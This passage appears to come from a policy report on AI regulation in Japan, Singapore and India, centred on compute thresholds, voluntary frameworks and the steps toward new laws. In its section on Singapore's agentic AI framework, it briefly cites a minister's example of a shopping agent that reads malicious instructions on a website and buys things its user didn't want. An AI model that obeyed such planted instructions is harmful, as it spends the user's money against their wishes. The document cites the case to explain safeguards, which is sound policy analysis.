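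The penalties may be small for a large developer. Infobae cites a report by the newspaper Nikkei of fines up to 100 million yen, about $627,000, though the outline gives no amount. The larger change for such a company would be officials' legal power to demand answers and issue orders, which the present Act does not give them.

In its outline, the working group saw no need to change Japan's policy of promoting AI to make the country more competitive, and called it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such. Officials evidently think they can keep that policy and still set binding rules for a few powerful developers. They doubted compute as a criterion in 2024 and 2025 but now list it as a candidate. They have not set a number, so Japan does not yet have a compute trigger. The government still plans a public consultation before it submits the bill to parliament in 2027.

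## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and the risk threshold it left undefined

Singapore's government guides AI companies mainly through three voluntary frameworks, published in 2019 for traditional AI, 2024 for generative AI and 2026 for AI agents. In the 2024 framework, officials wrote that policymakers could set risk thresholds and supervise models above them more closely, but the officials did not choose a measure of risk. When an MP asked about thresholds two years later, the government still gave no number.

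### Guidance for traditional and generative AI

The Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, published the first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and updated it in 2020. MCI, then the communications ministry, told parliament that the framework was meant to turn ethical principles into practices that companies could follow (MCI, 2023). It covers what officials call traditional AI, which learns from past data to make predictions, such as whether a bank's customer will repay a loan.

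To follow the guidance, the bank would put designated people in charge of the system, check it for bias, make its decisions explainable and keep humans accountable for them, according to a summary by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025), formerly MCI. A compute threshold would have been irrelevant to a simple credit model, which takes very little computation to train.

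In May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the communications and media sectors, extended the guidance to generative AI. It worked with the AI Verify Foundation, which it had set up to develop AI testing. Their *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* contains much more guidance for model developers.

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. To follow the framework, it would fine-tune the model to give safer answers and filter out harmful requests and replies. It would then publish a summary, which the framework compares to a food label, covering the types of training data, test results, safety measures, known risks and intended use. The company would give outside researchers a way to report flaws and would have time to fix them before they were made public, typically 90 days in the software industry. It would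 also bring in independent testers. After an incident, it might inform the public and the government, depending on the harm and how far AI was involved.

A company that skips these steps breaks no rule. The drafters left the choice of safety measures to the companies that develop and deploy AI, which they considered best placed to decide. In the same month, an MP, Razwana Begum Abdul Rahim, asked whether the national AI strategy required companies to assess risks before releasing AI to the public. In reply, MCI (2024) pointed to the best practices recommended in the 2019 framework.

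### The missing measure

The advice on disclosure ends with a passage on thresholds. The food label is a baseline for all models, and the drafters suggest that developers of advanced models consider disclosing more. For models that pose potentially high risks, such as advanced models with implications for national security or society, they write that greater transparency to government "will also be needed", and that there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" above which additional oversight would apply.

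These thresholds would apply to models rather than their uses, so a model could cross one before anyone had used it in a hospital or a bank. So in 2024 Singapore's officials accepted, at least in principle, the idea behind the upper tier of the EU's AI Act, that some models need extra supervision because of their capabilities.

But the drafters committed to very little. They described transparency to government as a need and thresholds only as an option. They did not say what the oversight would involve or who would do it, and "policymakers" could mean those of any country. They named no measure of risk, such as compute, parameter count, test results or number of users.

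The "food label" disclosure includes an overview of the computing infrastructure used for training, but the drafters connected this with environmental impact, noting that AI training and accelerated computing were driving up carbon emissions. An overview would not necessarily include the chip count and running time that an outsider needs to estimate training compute.

The drafters probably knew that other governments had set compute thresholds. The framework cites the EU's AI Act on incident reporting and President Biden's executive order on labelling AI-made content, and both documents contained such thresholds. The drafters gave no reason for leaving their own risk threshold undefined. They may have thought compute a poor measure, wanted other countries to agree on a measure first, or left the detail for later.

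They also left open how severe an incident must be before a company should formally report it. For comparison, they described the European rule for high-risk AI systems, which gives providers 15 days to report deaths, serious damage to health and certain other harms.

### A framework for agents

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the third framework in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA updated it in May (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

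This guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users take responsibility.

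Teo gives the example of a shopping agent that reads malicious instructions on a website and buys things its user didn't want. A retailer following the framework would limit the data and payment tools the agent can reach, and require a person to approve riskier purchases. It would also test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reports her view that safeguards should grow with the potential impact of an action. On that principle, an agent with access to a bank account needs tighter control than one that only drafts emails, even if the email agent runs on a far larger model.

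The framework is aimed at companies that deploy agents, which fits the government's wish for businesses to adopt AI. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* notes that businesses will be able to claim a 400% tax deduction on qualifying AI spending, up to S$50,000 a year, in 2027 and 2028. But guidance for deployers cannot be used to decide when a model's developer should come under extra oversight.

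IMDA has since taken up part of the food-label idea in its Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots. In September 2026, MDDI described these to parliament as a voluntary baseline for explaining a chatbot's capabilities, limits and safeguards. They don't provide the transparency to government that the 2024 drafters thought necessary for high-risk models.

The most direct question about thresholds came from the MP Alex Yeo, who asked in July 2026 which "key risk factors or thresholds" decide when a high-risk AI deployment warrants regulation. MDDI (2026) replied that this depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. A developer could not tell in advance from this answer whether its model would warrant regulation. However, Yeo had asked about deployments, so the ministry had no particular reason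 to discuss model size. When asked in August about possible tighter requirements for AI agents, MDDI referred back to its July reply.

### Testing as the alternative

Singapore has focused on tests that companies can choose to run, whereas the EU begins with a notification. IMDA's first toolkit, AI Verify, combines technical tests with a record of the company's own procedures. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* describes it as a way for companies to check that an AI system's results are fair and robust. IMDA made the software open-source.

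Project Moonshot is a newer toolkit for testing large language models. Singapore Law Watch's *Shaping robust governance of AI* says the toolkit helps organisations compare their systems' test results and find weaknesses they can fix. DataRobot, Resaro and the telecoms company Singtel were among its early users. The AI Verify Foundation has also worked with MLCommons, an international AI testing group, on a common benchmark for measuring how often language models produce hateful, toxic or violent content.

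In a simplified test of this kind, a company wants to know how easily users can provoke its customer-service chatbot into hateful replies. It connects the chatbot to a testing tool, which submits 1,000 provocative prompts and stores the answers. A person or a scoring program then marks each answer as hateful or acceptable. If 30 are hateful, the failure rate is 3%. The company then adds a filter and runs the same prompts again. If five answers are hateful this time, the rate is 0.5%, which suggests that the filter works on prompts like these.

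The result describes the chatbot's behaviour, which a compute figure cannot do, but its scope is narrow. A user may phrase an insult in a way that none of the 1,000 prompts covers, and a chatbot that is never hateful might still help somebody break into a computer network. In October 2023 IMDA and the foundation recommended an initial set of evaluations for language models, covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. The 2024 framework acknowledged that testing for dangerous capabilities was lacking, and that existing methods fell far short of a robust assessment of safety.

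The Singapore AI Safety Institute could do some of this harder work. But the government does not require frontier developers to give the institute access to their models, so testing before release depends on their cooperation. Even then, testing starts later than a compute notification would arrive.

### Why ministers have not wanted a general law

The oldest official argument is that it is too early to regulate AI. In March 2020, MCI told the MP Leon Perera that AI was "still nascent" and that the ministry had no immediate plans for new laws (MCI, 2020). In June 2023, Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI at that time. She wanted to learn how people were using it before deciding whether to do more, according to Newsio's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet* (2023), a repost of the interview.

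Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong made a similar argument that November. Goh (2023), in *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience*, reports him saying that Singapore needed experience with AI to regulate it well, and that his government, like most, knew no more about it than the technology industry did. MDDI gave a more technical reason in February 2026. Asked about making content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk AI tools, it said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

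A government that is still learning about AI has good reason to avoid detailed safety standards, which it might get wrong. Its lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to avoid a reporting duty, because the reports would help officials learn.

Officials have also argued that AI is too varied for a single set of rules. When the MP Tin Pei Ling asked in July 2023 about a new body to regulate AI, MCI answered that people use AI in so many sectors that it could not take a "one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every risk. Teo repeated this to parliament in January 2024 in *Stronger Frameworks for Ethical Use of AI Technology*. The objection is reasonable for a law that treats a hiring tool and a medical device alike, but it hardly applies to a compute trigger, which would cover only a few developers.

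Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said at a conference in Washington in April 2026 that Singapore's rules should be neither too tight nor so loose that companies "run wild", according to DPEX Network's *Singapore's rules on AI*.

In a written reply to parliament on 6 October 2026, Teo came closest to arguing against duties on frontier developers. The government asks these companies for information and for access to their models where appropriate, but does not require access. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* quotes her two reasons: access to a model does not necessarily give a complete picture of its risks, and a rigid requirement could backfire if companies responded by sharing less.

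Her first reason concerns access, and has little bearing on a rule that only requires a company to report a training run. Her second could also apply to a compute trigger, since a company might send the required form and stop talking informally. She gave no example of this. By contrast, Japanese officials cited businesses that had not cooperated with voluntary inquiries as a reason for binding powers. Singapore may still value goodwill more. In November, Teo welcomed the new activities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had announced in the country as "positive momentum".

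None of these statements mentions training compute. Singapore's officials have not publicly proposed a compute trigger and then dropped it, and their arguments against regulation are about other things. Their reason for not using compute to define the risk threshold is therefore unknown.

Singaporean politicians discuss computing power as something the country needs to secure. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that companies in Singapore and four other countries would need export licences for advanced chips, because it saw a high risk of diversion to China. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Teo promised to help legitimate businesses keep their access. In July an MP had raised a similar worry about an American order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. MDDI (2026) agreed that access to frontier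 models was helpful for uses such as advanced research.

### Where Singapore did legislate

The government is willing to pass laws against particular harms. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act of 2024 targets digitally generated or manipulated content that misrepresents candidates during elections. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams, including those that use AI. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act is meant to help victims of online harm, but ministers said in February 2026 that it had not yet come into effect.

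Laws that weren't written for AI also apply to it. Under the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act, employers that use AI to choose staff will have to meet the same standard of fairness as those that don't. MDDI told an MP who had asked about gaps in liability that courts can apply contract law and tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, to damage caused by a language model. Regulators in sectors such as finance and healthcare also issue guidelines. MDDI sees these partly as a trial, since they may not require compliance at first but give agencies feedback for later policy.

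In its July 2026 reply to Yeo, MDDI said the government goes further when it finds existing measures inadequate and can design a suitable response, and it gave the elections law as its example. That case was fairly easy to define because the law protects a small group of people for a limited period. A candidate can also say whether a speech in a video took place, so nobody has to measure the capabilities of the model that made the video.

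Frontier models seem to meet the first of the ministry's conditions. On 2 October 2026, Teo said frontier AI companies' safeguards were important but insufficient, partly because malicious users can use models that anyone can download and run. Designing a response is more likely to be the difficulty. If officials believe that tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, they have no obvious way to write a legal standard for passing one. A duty to notify could work without such a test but would still require a threshold, and the government has not decided what to measure.

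### The position at the end of 2026

The Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal systems, reports that Singapore has no cross-sector AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act. The government does plan to regulate some of the infrastructure that AI runs on. Its Digital Infrastructure Bill would require major cloud companies and data centres to hold licences, according to Withers' *Singapore Business Updates* (2026). The bill is meant to promote security, resilience and environmental sustainability. The licences would cover the infrastructure, not the models that customers train on it.

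Ministers had nonetheless become more open to binding rules by the autumn. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said AI would need something similar in time. In her October reply she said the government was studying stronger measures for essential services and other high-risk uses, including more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, and tighter regulatory oversight. These measures would still depend on where an organisation uses AI. The next day her colleague Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government would welcome frontier developers taking greater responsibility for finding and managing risks before wide deployment, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reports.

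Singapore has asked for more AI oversight internationally than it requires at home. At the United Nations in September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore also joined an international call for control of frontier AI. The call's demands include mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Two weeks after the call appeared, Teo told parliament that Singapore did not require access to models. The two positions are compatible if the government thinks that requiring access works only when many countries do it together, but Teo did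 not make that argument in her reply.

On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more modest proposal of his own, suggesting to other leaders that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. He wanted it to include near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting requirements, and preferred starting flexibly to building an elaborate international system. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that the participants would begin by agreeing on common categories of incident, which the 2024 framework had also left undefined.

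## India's path from a permission rule to voluntary guidelines

In March 2024, India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models to the public. Two weeks later it dropped the demand. In November 2025 it published guidelines that rely on existing law and voluntary measures. A year after that, officials were preparing a law, possibly with separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. None of the papers the ministry published during these stages contains a compute threshold.

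### The permission rule of March 2024

In 2023 the government told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI's growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. The permission rule came instead in an advisory, a less formal notice of how a ministry expects companies to act under existing rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued it on 1 March 2024 as a follow-up to a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes.

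The main clause, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, allowed platforms to offer an "under-testing / unreliable" model to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". It covered generative AI as well as software and algorithms in general.

Officials seem to have had the coming national election in mind. The advisory came just before the vote and after a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot, which had given an unwelcome answer when a journalist asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist (Internet Governance Project, *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory*, 2024). The advisory also asked platforms to label AI systems as fallible, warn users about errors through a pop-up, and mark AI-made content so that others could trace it. Platforms also had to guard against bias (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024).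 These measures concern what chatbots tell voters and would do little about a thoroughly tested model that could help someone attack a power grid.

The advisory did not make clear which models it covered. The word "unreliable" could apply to every chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. Read narrowly, the clause could cover a student's experimental model but not a frontier model. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, said on social media that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not. His distinction was based on the size of the platform rather than the size of the model.

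Start-ups complained that the rule would hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, and MeitY issued a revised version on 15 March. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text. Sources disagree about what remained of the rule. According to the Mondaq article, eight large platforms still needed permission. But according to Eastern Mirror's *India vs AI risks* (2024), which carries a news agency report from the day after the revision, big platforms no longer needed permission and were asked only to label under-tested models. The second account is more likely, since Nachiappan also writes of a withdrawal.

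India proposed a rule for AI models and dropped it, but the rule was based on reliability, so its failure is weak evidence about how a compute threshold would have fared. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have addressed both complaints, because companies could have worked out whether it covered them and hardly any start-up could have afforded to cross it. Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of a nimble government, but a reversal was also likely because the ministry had announced the rule before deciding whom it should cover.

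### A test of capability and reach

The government had already begun a slower process in 2023, when it set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group drafted a report, *AI Governance Guidelines Development*, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. This history appears in an annex to the final document, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

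The subcommittee wanted the government to seek voluntary commitments from industry, including baseline commitments for "high capability/widely deployed systems". This category singled out a group of models for extra care, much as the upper tier of the EU's AI Act does. But it was based on capability and breadth of deployment, not compute, and it set no numerical threshold.

Take a company that trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

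6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of the European threshold. If a messaging service then offers the model to 200 million Indians, it is widely deployed and the subcommittee would want commitments from its developer, but a compute trigger at 10^25 would not cover the model.

If a laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and let only its own engineers use it, a compute trigger would cover the model from the planning stage. The Indian test would cover it only if someone had established that its capabilities were high and if high capability alone were enough. The slash in the phrase leaves unclear whether the model must also be widely deployed.

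The Indian test comes too late for a government that wants early warning, because nobody can measure a model's capability or reach before training. It is still better than a compute threshold for a government concerned with how many people a faulty model could harm, since training compute has no connection with the number of users.

The subcommittee could leave the term "high capability" vague because it was asking for voluntary commitments. The term was therefore never a legal trigger, and a company that misjudged whether its system qualified risked no penalty.

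The final guidelines omit the phrase. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the January report, and in July 2025 it formed a committee to review them and write a new text. The three subcommittee members named in the annex, Balaraman Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, all joined this committee, and Ravindran chaired it, so a change of authors does not explain the omission. The guidelines instead vary voluntary measures according to how a system is used. Low-risk applications might need only transparency reports and a complaints procedure, while those in sensitive fields such as health or finance might need more safeguards.

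The closest remnant of the earlier category is in an annex on types of voluntary framework, which lists as an example the G7's Hiroshima code for developers of "advanced AI systems". Japan also drew on this code. The committee did not recommend that any particular developer sign it, and did not explain why the earlier category had gone. The new approach fits the committee's general preference for regulating uses, since a category based on capability would look out of place alongside that preference.

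### Applications, not the technology

The guidelines state that preference at the start: India's approach "in general" is to govern applications through the relevant sectoral regulators, and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". This is the most direct official argument against a rule on models in any of the three countries. It would apply equally to a compute trigger, a parameter limit or a licence for model developers, none of which the committee discussed separately.

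Under this approach, the Reserve Bank of India can set requirements for a bank's AI lending system. The company that trained the underlying language model has no such regulator, because training general-purpose models is not a regulated sector. The closest equivalent is MeitY, which the guidelines make responsible for overall AI regulation but also for promoting AI.

The committee gave three main reasons for a light approach. It described India's primary goal at this stage as using AI for economic growth, inclusive development and global competitiveness. It thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. It also did not want to impose burdensome rules while the Indian industry was still young. One of its seven guiding principles, adapted from a Reserve Bank committee, puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint" when other things are equal.

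The committee therefore concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". Both qualifications leave room for a different answer later. The second is puzzling, because the same document recommends, as a short-term task, that India develop a risk assessment framework. The committee had reviewed the literature and listed categories of risk, but had not estimated how likely or serious those risks were in India.

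The case for existing law is strongest for ordinary harms. An annex matches examples of harm with statutes, such as the Information Technology Act for impersonation with deepfakes, the Consumer Protection Act for misleading claims about an AI service, and several anti-discrimination laws for biased hiring tools. The annex is only illustrative, but it has no example of an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a loss of control over an AI system. The committee included both among its main categories of risk, and they are the kind of risk that compute triggers are meant to address.

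Some binding duties do apply. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. The committee considered that these rules cover AI systems built into cloud platforms and critical infrastructure. The reporting duty applies only after an incident. If criminals used a frontier model to break into an Indian hospital, the hospital would have to report the intrusion, but the guidelines would not have required the model's developer to report the training run.

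The committee took the risk of losing control of AI systems seriously. It recommended human review at critical decision points and, where a system acts too fast for human review, automatic safeguards such as the circuit breakers used in algorithmic trading. For critical sectors, it wanted regular testing and audit trails. In its summary of recommendations, it used the word "require" for human oversight. But it tied these safeguards to places where a failure would do damage, such as power grids, and did not ask developers to test models for dangerous behaviour before release.

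The document's other advice to regulators makes early intervention even harder. It advises them to give priority to "real and present harm", or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and calls for a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm in India. To collect that evidence, the committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report in confidence without fear of penalties. This is a sensible way to learn about frequent harms, but it works badly for rare and very large ones because the first incident recorded could be the disaster itself. A compute trigger assumes instead that officials should sometimes examine a model before anyone has evidence of harm.

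The guidelines also advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licensing, "unless deemed necessary". The committee did not mention the 2024 advisory here, but a rule requiring permission to release a model fits that description. A compute trigger doesn't have to involve approval or licensing. The European version requires notice rather than a licence, and an Indian official could have accepted this advice in full and still supported a trigger that required a one-page notification.

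### Computing power in the guidelines

*India AI Governance Guidelines* nearly always treats compute as something India lacks. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, complains that a few global players control most of the world's computing capacity, data and models. The committee recommended wider access to compute, including the government's pool of subsidised chips. It also connected compute with safety, but in the opposite way to Europe. Developers need computing power to run safety evaluations and check that their safeguards work for a large population, so a shortage of it creates risk.

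The one exception is a passage on transparency, where the committee wrote that regulators need to see how resources, including data and compute, flow through the development and deployment of AI. An official who knew where large amounts of compute went would have much of the information that a compute trigger provides. But the committee proposed only that "suitable frameworks may be explored", without suggesting a reporting threshold or a duty to report.

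An annex summarises the AI rules of 13 foreign jurisdictions in a sentence or two each. The entry on the EU describes a law that sorts systems by level of risk, with strict requirements for high-risk applications. It leaves out the duties for general-purpose models and the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The entry on South Korea also leaves out that country's compute threshold.

This supports only limited conclusions, because the summaries are very short and some were out of date when the guidelines appeared. The annex calls Singapore's framework for generative AI a draft, a year and a half after the final version, and describes Canada's AI bill as under parliamentary review, although it had lapsed in January 2025. Several committee members worked on AI professionally and had probably heard of the European threshold, but the document does not show whether they considered one for India.

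### How voluntary measures could become binding

The committee presented voluntary measures as a first step. It wrote that some of them may become mandatory as the industry matures, and that sectoral regulators would enforce them. It expected the voluntary period to produce evidence for binding rules, and suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. Its long-term plan includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities", so capability could still be a reason for legislation even though it was no longer a test for voluntary commitments.

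The committee did not define a mature industry or say what evidence would justify the change. Leaving enforcement to sectoral regulators also raises the earlier problem of who regulates the developers of frontier models. The Reserve Bank can turn a voluntary practice into a rule for banks, but someone would have to choose a regulator for those developers before the same could be done for them.

India's technical standards show how voluntary rules can become compulsory. On 25 February 2026 the government notified standards for cloud computing, data-centre performance and AI ethics, which companies are free to ignore. To make them compulsory, it would have to issue a Quality Control Order, according to Mint's *In a first, India notifies cloud, data centre and AI ethics standards*. Officials told Mint that notification could be a first step towards such orders. Another official opposed issuing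 them for now, because domestic production was still growing and compulsion could be counterproductive, according to Business Standard's *BIS norms for data centres, cloud and AI will boost uniformity*. The procedure is simple, and the government can delay using it for as long as it considers the industry young.

### The AI Safety Institute

The committee gave much of the technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up under its national AI programme. The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such bodies. The institute would act as a hub for other organisations. The guidelines give it no power to demand access to a model and no rule for deciding which models to test first. A compute threshold could have been used to draw up a list of models to test first,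 without creating any legal duty.

The institute had made a slow start. A year after the guidelines, Mint's *AI governance* (2026) still describes efforts to make it operational. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reports that officials are "considering" a safety institute as part of their plans for regulation, as if none existed. On either account, India had little capacity to examine frontier models in 2026. Notifications would have been of limited use without staff to read them. This would be a reasonable practical reason for not having a trigger, but officials have not offered it.

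### Criticism of relying on existing law

Hindustan Times reports that critics thought the guidelines left gaps on autonomous agents and on who is accountable for harm. N. S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer who founded the online-safety organisation Cybersaathi, told NDTV that India needs a robust AI law soon. She accepts that the government can use its rules for online intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content, such as social networks) as a stopgap, but argues that regulation has to reach anyone who uses AI. She also wants specific criminal offences, which she thinks would deter people in a way that general laws do not.

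The drafting committee had already conceded that the Information Technology Act of 2000 has a broad definition of an intermediary, which includes cyber cafes but does not clearly cover a system that writes its own answers. It recommended amending the Act to settle who is responsible for what, and proposed that a company's liability depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. The remaining disagreement is whether amendments are enough. Officials defend them on grounds of cost, and one told NDTV that the government would use existing legislation where necessary to avoid adding to the regulatory burden.

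Nappinai's list of needs includes permissible development and use, intellectual property, watermarks, privacy and AI-related crimes, but not a compute trigger. As in Japan's public consultation, people who wanted stricter law were mostly thinking of harms that models of any size can cause.

### Labels and a coordinating body

After the guidelines, India's first binding AI-specific change dealt with one of these harms. In February 2026, MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to cover synthetically generated content, particularly deepfakes. Mondaq's *DPDP Act And AI* explains that the largest social media platforms, identified by their number of users, must now tell people to declare AI-made content and must also take their own steps to deal with it.

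Suppose a user posts an AI-generated video of a film star endorsing a fraudulent investment. The platform normally has "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what its users post. It keeps that protection only if it asked the user whether the video was synthetic and carried out the checks the rules require. Otherwise, a victim of the fraud may be able to hold it responsible. The rule therefore works without a licence or a new regulator, and it applies regardless of the size of the model that made the video.

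In April MeitY set up the coordinating body that the committee had recommended, under the name AI Governance and Economic Group, along with an expert committee to advise it. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would press for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. Only five months earlier the guidelines had described a separate law as unnecessary, and four months earlier Krishnan had said that none was planned.

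In July, Ojha (2026) went further, reporting in the Hindi edition of Business Standard (*AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, "Preparing Strict Rules for AI!") that a new law might contain a broad risk framework that companies would have to follow when they launched new AI services in India. This would still regulate services at launch, so a developer that trained a model but did not offer it to Indians would presumably fall outside it.

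### The report about GPU clusters

According to an August 2026 news report, officials were discussing the registration of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The report remains unconfirmed, and it is no basis for saying that India is preparing a compute rule. Registration would be a rule on clusters, which is easy to confuse with a rule on models.

Unlike a compute trigger for models, a cluster rule would most naturally use FLOP per second or the number of chips. President Biden's executive order had a reporting rule for models and also required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission assumes.

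A small cluster can complete a large training run if it has enough time, so the number of chips in a cluster doesn't determine how much compute a training run uses. With each H100 running at half its peak speed, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in about 234 days. A register of clusters with at least 5,000 chips would omit the 1,000-chip cluster but include a 20,000-chip cluster that only answers customers' questions and never trains a model.

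| | Rule on models | Rule on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Total operations used in training | Speed or number of chips |
| Who reports | The model's developer | The owner or operator of the chips |
| Earliest warning | When the developer plans the run | When the operator builds or expands the cluster |
| Model trained abroad and sold in India | Covered, if the law reaches foreign companies | Not covered |
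| Cluster used only to run finished models | Not covered | Covered |

The row about models trained abroad matters most for India. Indians mainly use foreign frontier models, and a register of domestic clusters would give the government no information about those models. The register could help with other aims, such as planning electricity supply or checking who uses publicly subsidised chips. It would also give regulators some of the information about compute flows that the 2025 committee thought they needed.

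Senior officials have continued to talk about compute mainly as something to make cheaper. At the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, Krishnan described how the government subsidises access to AI chips. Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* mentions that other speakers at his session demonstrated hardware-enabled verification, which uses the chips themselves to help check claims about AI. The article does not suggest that Krishnan proposed using such tools for regulation.

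### Towards a law

On 8 October 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. He called for a "techno-legal" approach. The 2025 committee had used that term for building legal requirements into a system's design, for example with software that enforces a person's consent to the use of their data.

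Two weeks later he was more definite. He told a conference in Delhi on 23 October that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold when we should come up with a law". He was not referring to a measured threshold. He wanted humans to keep control of models and agents and to have some way of stopping them if they went out of control, and he wanted Indian rules to match those of other countries. He also repeated a familiar objection that Europe stifles growth by trying to "swat" innovations early. Hindustan Times took his remarks to mean a law about harms, not a licensing system. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026) was more cautious, noting that the minister had not said whether he meant a standalone statute or amendments to existing ones.

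Vaishnaw's complaint about Europe is broad enough to include its compute threshold, but he did not mention the threshold. His wish for global alignment could even be a reason for India to adopt one, since California, South Korea and the EU all use compute thresholds, although aligning with Singapore would be a reason not to.

Some MeitY officials still preferred to leave AI regulation to the regulators of particular industries. One told Hindustan Times (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*) that the government could be "a little tight" in critical sectors such as banking, but that if MeitY itself became strict, "it affects everyone". Like Singapore's argument against one-size-fits-all rules, this is a weak objection to a rule that would cover only a few frontier developers.

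By mid-November the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, which relies on unnamed sources. A matching report on 16 November in Akila News, a Gujarati outlet, also describes testing before public release as a possible condition. If the reports are right, India could return to a version of its 2024 permission rule, this time limited to the models that worry officials most.

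The sources did not explain how the law would identify those models. It could use training compute, test results, the number of users, or designation by officials. It could also start from the January 2025 phrase about high capability and wide deployment, but a binding rule, unlike a voluntary one, would have to define those terms.

The reports also conflict on how far the work had got. NDTV Profit's sources said the draft law was in its final stages. Officials who spoke to NDTV said the consultation paper was still going through internal checks, and that drafting would start after other ministries and then the public had commented on it. They also expected to build on existing laws before creating a comprehensive new one. The officials' account gives more detail about the procedure and fits the delay better, since Vaishnaw's 30 days had run out on 7 November without a paper. NDTV Profit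 expected the paper in December at the earliest, with perhaps 60 days for comments, and a bill in parliament's Budget Session, which usually opens around the end of January.

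## Innovation costs and the absence of domestic frontier developers

If India, Japan or Singapore set separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, nearly all of those models would at first be foreign. Critics of compute triggers can use this fact to argue either that a trigger would hold back local companies that are trying to catch up, or that it would be pointless because no local company is big enough to cross the threshold. These arguments often appear together, although they depend on opposite assumptions about local companies.

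### The premises

The argument from innovation costs has three premises:

1. A compute trigger imposes costs on the developers it covers.
2. Those developers include companies that the country wants to grow.
3. The costs would slow these companies down by more than the trigger's benefits justify.

Officials in Japan and India have made broader versions of this argument, against binding duties or burdensome rules in general.

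The argument from absence needs only two premises:

1. A compute trigger is useful only if it covers domestic developers.
2. No domestic developer will cross the threshold.

None of the official papers discussed so far uses this argument against a compute trigger. The Indian committee came closest when it described the country's industry as young, but its argument was that rules would be a burden.

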